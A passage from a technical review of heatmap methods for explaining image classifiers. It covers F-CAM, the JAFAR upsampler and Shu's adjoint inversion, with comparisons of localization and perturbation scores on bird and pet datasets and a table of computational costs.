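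The results are consistent with this. On the birds, the best and worst coarse heatmaps were 13.7 points apart, but only 2.1 points apart after F-CAM. Scores near 100% leave less room for differences, but the guidance that all the decoders share probably also hides much of what made the original heatmaps different. The 2021 version of *F-CAM* also reports classification accuracy. The VGG-16 network used with Grad-CAM classified only 24.8% of the birds correctly, yet F-CAM placed 87.5% of its boxes correctly.

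The foreground map also isn't tied to a class, so it can't show what supports "dog" and what supports "cat" in the same image. The trained decoder uses the classifier's feature maps but not its final layer, so replacing that layer's weights with random numbers would change the predictions but leave the F-CAM heatmap unchanged. Likewise, in the VGG-16 with a blind area, the decoder could outline an animal that has no effect on the head's output, since the animal still activates the feature maps.

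The training objective pushes every pixel towards 0 or 1, as Belharbi and colleagues explain, so the crisp edges don't indicate high classifier confidence either. The near-binary values make the boxes less sensitive to the threshold, which helps when producing object labels.

### Enlarging the feature maps with a trained network

A newer approach enlarges the feature maps before any class weighting. Couairon, Chambon and colleagues (2025), in *JAFAR*, train an upsampler that uses the original image as a guide. To train it without labels, they shrink an image by a factor of two to four, pass both versions through a frozen network, and have the upsampler predict the larger version's feature maps from the smaller version's. The upsampler trains only on small grids, such as 8 × 8 to 32 × 32, but can then go from 32 × 32 to 448 × 448.

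Each new value is a weighted average of the coarse cells:

$$\hat A^k_p=\sum_q a_{pq}\,A^k_q,\qquad a_{pq}\ge 0,\quad \sum_q a_{pq}=1.$$

The weights $a_{pq}$ depend on how well the image at pixel $p$ matches each cell $q$, and they are the same for every feature map. Applying CAM's class weights to the enlarged maps therefore gives

$$\sum_k w^c_k\,\hat A^k_p=\sum_q a_{pq}\,M^c_q,$$

where $M^c$ is the ordinary coarse heatmap. Every pixel of the sharp heatmap is an average of the coarse heatmap's cells. The class evidence is no finer than before, and the image determines where the edges go. If a bird's head and back share one coarse cell, the upsampler has no class information with which to tell them apart.

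Couairon and colleagues evaluate their upsampler on CAM heatmaps, among other applications. *FeatUp* (2024) also tests its earlier upsampler on CAM heatmaps. It uses Average Drop, on the reasoning that a more precise heatmap should keep the classifier more confident, but a broad heatmap does that too.

### Adjoint inversion

In April 2026, Shu (2026), in *Adjoint Inversion Reveals Holographic Superposition and Destructive Interference in CNN Classifiers*, proposed turning each feature map back into a full-size picture:

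1. Keep one feature map from the last layer and set the others to zero.
2. Send its activations back through the frozen network, using the same arithmetic as backpropagation.
3. At the boundaries between stages, subtract each grid's average, rescale its values to a standard spread, and apply a learned scale and offset.
4. Repeat for every feature map, then add up the pictures using the class weights.

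Write $P^k$ for the colour picture from feature map $k$. The heatmap's value at pixel $p$ is the length of the combined colour vector:

$$L^c_p=\Big\lVert\sum_k w^c_k\,P^k_p\Big\rVert_2.$$

The method still uses one weight per feature map, but that weight multiplies a full-size picture instead of a 7 × 7 grid. Only the scales and offsets in step 3 are trained. They are trained to make the pictures, weighted by the strength of each feature map, add up to the original image.

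Each picture shows most of the scene, whichever feature map it comes from. The object stands out only after the negative class weights cancel much of the shared content. When Shu tested ConvNeXt-Base on the CUB birds, 42.5% of the squared pixel values fell on the bird with either the positive or the negative weights alone, and 72.2% did with both. Discarding the negative weights would therefore bring back the background, at least for this method.

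Shu compared the heatmaps with those of Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM on ConvNeXt-Base, using the birds and a collection of cat and dog photographs. The table shows the best result among the three CAM methods for each measure:

| Measure | Birds: adjoint inversion | Birds: best CAM method | Pets: adjoint inversion | Pets: best CAM method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.762 | 0.628 | 0.817 | 0.746 |
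| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.164 | 0.409 | 0.384 | 0.571 |
| Pointing game (higher is better) | 88.8% | 70.5% | 46.0% | 40.9% |
| Mean IoU (higher is better) | 0.319 | 0.576 | 0.428 | 0.470 |

Score-CAM had the best mean IoU on both collections. On the birds, adjoint inversion had the lowest of the four methods, despite doing best on both perturbation tests. Shu's explanation is that its heatmaps concentrate on small, distinctive parts, while Score-CAM's smooth blobs cover more of the body. These results favor Score-CAM for outlining objects and adjoint inversion for finding which pixels affect the prediction.

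Fine detail alone may explain some of adjoint inversion's lead in deletion, but probably not all of it. The lead on the birds was 0.245, while the two kinds of random heatmap that Muzellec and colleagues tested differed by 0.067. Adjoint inversion also did better on insertion. A fairer comparison would include a method with a finer grid, since the three other methods normally use the last layer's coarse one.

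The heatmap may also misrepresent what contributed to the class score. The learned scales and offsets serve to reconstruct the image, so the pictures may contain edges that the classifier never used. The rescaling in step 3 also largely removes differences in strength between feature maps, and the class formula doesn't restore them. If two maps have the same class weight, but one averages 2 and the other 0.02, the first contributes 100 times as much to the score. Yet their pictures could have nearly equal influence on the heatmap.

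### What each method costs

| Method | Work for each image | Extra training | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tucker map | One forward pass and a decomposition | None | None |
| CAMERAS | Seven forward and backward passes, most on enlarged images | None | None |
| F-CAM | One forward pass through the classifier and decoder | A decoder for each classifier | Image classes, plus some boxes or outlines for tuning |
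| JAFAR | One forward pass through the network and upsampler | 100,000 steps | None |
| Adjoint inversion | One backward pass per feature map | 10,000 steps for each classifier | None |

The Tucker map takes about 2.5 times as long as EigenCAM. CAMERAS needs much more computation than seven passes at the usual input size, because an image 1,000 pixels wide has 20 times as many pixels as one 224 pixels wide. If its seven sizes are evenly spaced, it needs roughly 60 times the computation of Grad-CAM. On transformers, computation rises even faster with input size, because attention compares every patch with every other. Couairon and colleagues warn that enlarging inputs can also introduce artefacts into the feature maps.

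Once trained, F-CAM took 18.5 milliseconds to produce a heatmap on ResNet-50, compared with 27.8 milliseconds for Grad-CAM and 9.3 seconds for Score-CAM, according to the supplement to *F-CAM*. The decoder adds about 9 million parameters to ResNet-50's 24 million. F-CAM trains using only image classes, but Belharbi and colleagues chose its settings using 1,000 additional bird images with marked boxes, and 2,500 outlined images for OpenImages. A user without such images would have to guess the settings.

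Adjoint inversion is slow because its rescaling depends on each feature map's own values, which prevents a single backward pass from handling all the maps together. ConvNeXt-Base has 1,024 feature maps in its last layer, so it needs 1,024 backward calculations per image, although many of them can run in parallel.
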